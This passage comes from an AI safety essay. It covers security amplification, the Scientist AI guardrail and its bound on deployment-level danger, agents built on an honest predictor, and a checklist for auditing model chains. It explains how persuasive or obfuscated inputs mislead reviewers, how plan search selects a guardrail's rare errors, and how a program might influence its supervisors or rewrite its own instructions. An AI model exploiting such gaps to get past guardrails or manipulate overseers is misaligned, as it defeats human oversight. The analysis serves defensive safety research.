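Repeating a query removes random mistakes, but it doesn't help when a particular input makes every copy fail. If an honest and careful reviewer accepts a false conclusion after reading a long, cleverly written argument for it, a thousand copies of that reviewer would accept it too. Christiano calls the task of making such inputs harder to find *security amplification*, the counterpart of reliability amplification. He prefers to measure how hard it would be to find a bad input, because a system with many bad inputs can be safe in practice if nobody can discover one.

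He suggests dividing an input so finely that no copy sees enough of it to be affected. One copy might read a single sentence of the argument, and another might judge only whether that sentence follows from two others. No copy then reads all of an attack that depends on the emotional effect of ten pages. Short inputs are also easier to test. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million two-word messages, which developers could test in full, but 10³⁰ ten-word messages, which are far too many to test.

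This protection has drawbacks similar to those of isolation in general, since someone who reads only one sentence may miss what it means in context. An attack may also work through the argument as a whole, because a dishonest argument can consist entirely of sentences that look acceptable one at a time, as obfuscated arguments do. Security amplification would succeed only if it were harder to mislead the whole tree with such an argument than to mislead one person with a persuasive page, and nobody has shown that this is true in general. For the six-part report, a sensible compromise would be to keep long answers away from anyone with the authority to act on them, and to have other people extract specific claims for checking.

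### A guarantee for an entire deployment

The most developed mathematical argument about safety over many queries comes from Bengio and colleagues. It concerns Scientist AI, a predictor they propose for estimating how probable statements are, rather than existing language models. Before the system releases an answer, its guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a specified harmful event, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

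Limiting the risk from each answer is not enough, because small increases add up. Suppose the event has a one-in-a-million chance if the system never answers, and each answer it releases raises the odds by 1%. After 1,000 releases, the odds have risen by a factor of 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, and the chance of the event is about 2%. Even if each release raised the odds by only 0.07%, they would roughly double over 1,000 releases. These figures assume that the effects multiply, and the operators of a real deployment would have to establish how they combine.

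Bengio and colleagues therefore define danger in terms of the whole deployment. They compare the odds of the harmful event if the system follows its guardrail throughout with the odds if it never answers. A predictor is *dangerous* if the logarithm of the ratio exceeds a limit that people have chosen. An ideal reasoner would assign these odds from the same training data, so the definition covers only dangers that could be foreseen from that data.

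Their theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They sort all the predictors that training might produce into bands, so that those in one band have about the same total error. Let F be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. Let C be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of a band. Then, at every point in training,

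chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × F.

In each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than F and ends at no more than C × F. The average across bands cannot exceed the highest band's fraction, so the overall chance is also at most C × F. If F were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

The hard part is showing that C and F are small. The example given for F is a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 bad replies to each, all of which the predictor wrongly judged safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. A predictor is dangerous only if its errors fall on the replies that would cause the harm, and most predictors with the same total error spread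 their mistakes over unrelated questions.

The example is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so tiny almost entirely because the example does assume it. A predictor that assigns high probability to one false claim, such as that cutting off one's friends is a healthy way to recover, could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1% of predictors in the band did this, F could be as high as 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate can fail in a similar way if training hardly penalizes the harmful errors. They expect this to be rare because the false claim would contradict the rest of the data, which is plausible but not proven.

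For C, they rely on a training process that never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers in the world. Such training doesn't directly favor dangerous predictors over others with the same error, although it could still favor them by accident. Researchers can't calculate C or F directly, but they could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that F is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

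Scientist AI would also treat a hostile AI author as one possible explanation of its data, whereas a language model might continue the document as that author would. Someone could ask Scientist AI how likely that explanation is. Assigning it a high probability should raise Scientist AI's estimates of harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

### Building an agent on an honest predictor

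The guarantee doesn't cover agents, groups of interacting predictors, deliberate misuse, training data designed to cause harm, or honest mistakes that aren't coordinated. Bengio and colleagues still think people could build a safe agent around such a predictor, in response to the objection that a useful AI has to be an agent because it has to search for information, run experiments and use tools. They would put the goals in the scaffold, as explicit code that people can audit, and use the predictor to veto actions that seem likely to cause harm.

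They say a tool should serve only to make the answer to the current question more accurate, and its results should reach the predictor as information to consider. They also say developers must not train the predictor on how well its actions turn out, because that would bring back the pressure to steer the world, which the design is meant to remove. They leave the design of a full agent, and the case for its safety, to later work.

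Explicit goals would be an improvement over goals hidden in a model's weights. An auditor could see that the program in the earlier example ranks actions by the chance of acceptance. But the auditor could know the goal and still not know what plans the program will find, which is Veedrac's main concern.

Selection also makes the guardrail less reliable. Suppose a scaffold searches through 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one harmful plan gets through. If harmful plans score higher because they take shortcuts, the scaffold will then choose one that got through. The search thus selects the predictor's dangerous errors, even though they were scattered and accidental. This weakens the argument that dangerous predictors are rare because their errors must be coordinated,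 since the scaffold can do the coordinating. That argument is strongest when the scaffold runs a fixed set of queries and people choose the action.

### Questions to ask about a chain

Someone judging a particular chain could work through these questions:

- Is the model still a predictor, or has later training given it aims that could affect every answer?
- How improbable is the full condition of each query, including any earlier answers it contains, and how would the risk change if the group's estimates were wrong by a factor of ten?
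- How many answers does the group discard for each one it keeps? Multiply these numbers over all the steps. Six steps with ten versions each give a million.
- Would a harmful or careless answer score better than a good one on the measure the group uses to choose?
- Does any program choose actions by their predicted effects? If so, what exactly does it rank them by, and could it reach that result by influencing the people who supervise it?
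- Can the program create new queries, run code that a model has written, or change its own instructions without a person's approval?
- What could any two parts do together that neither could do alone? If the answer is worrying, do those parts come from the same model, and can information pass between them?
- Would serious harm take one bad answer or many? If it would take many, could a single mistaken belief or a single search produce them all?
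- How much extra risk will the group accept from the whole chain, and at what number of queries will it stop?
- Who understands how the parts fit together, and does that person see the finished product before anyone acts on it?
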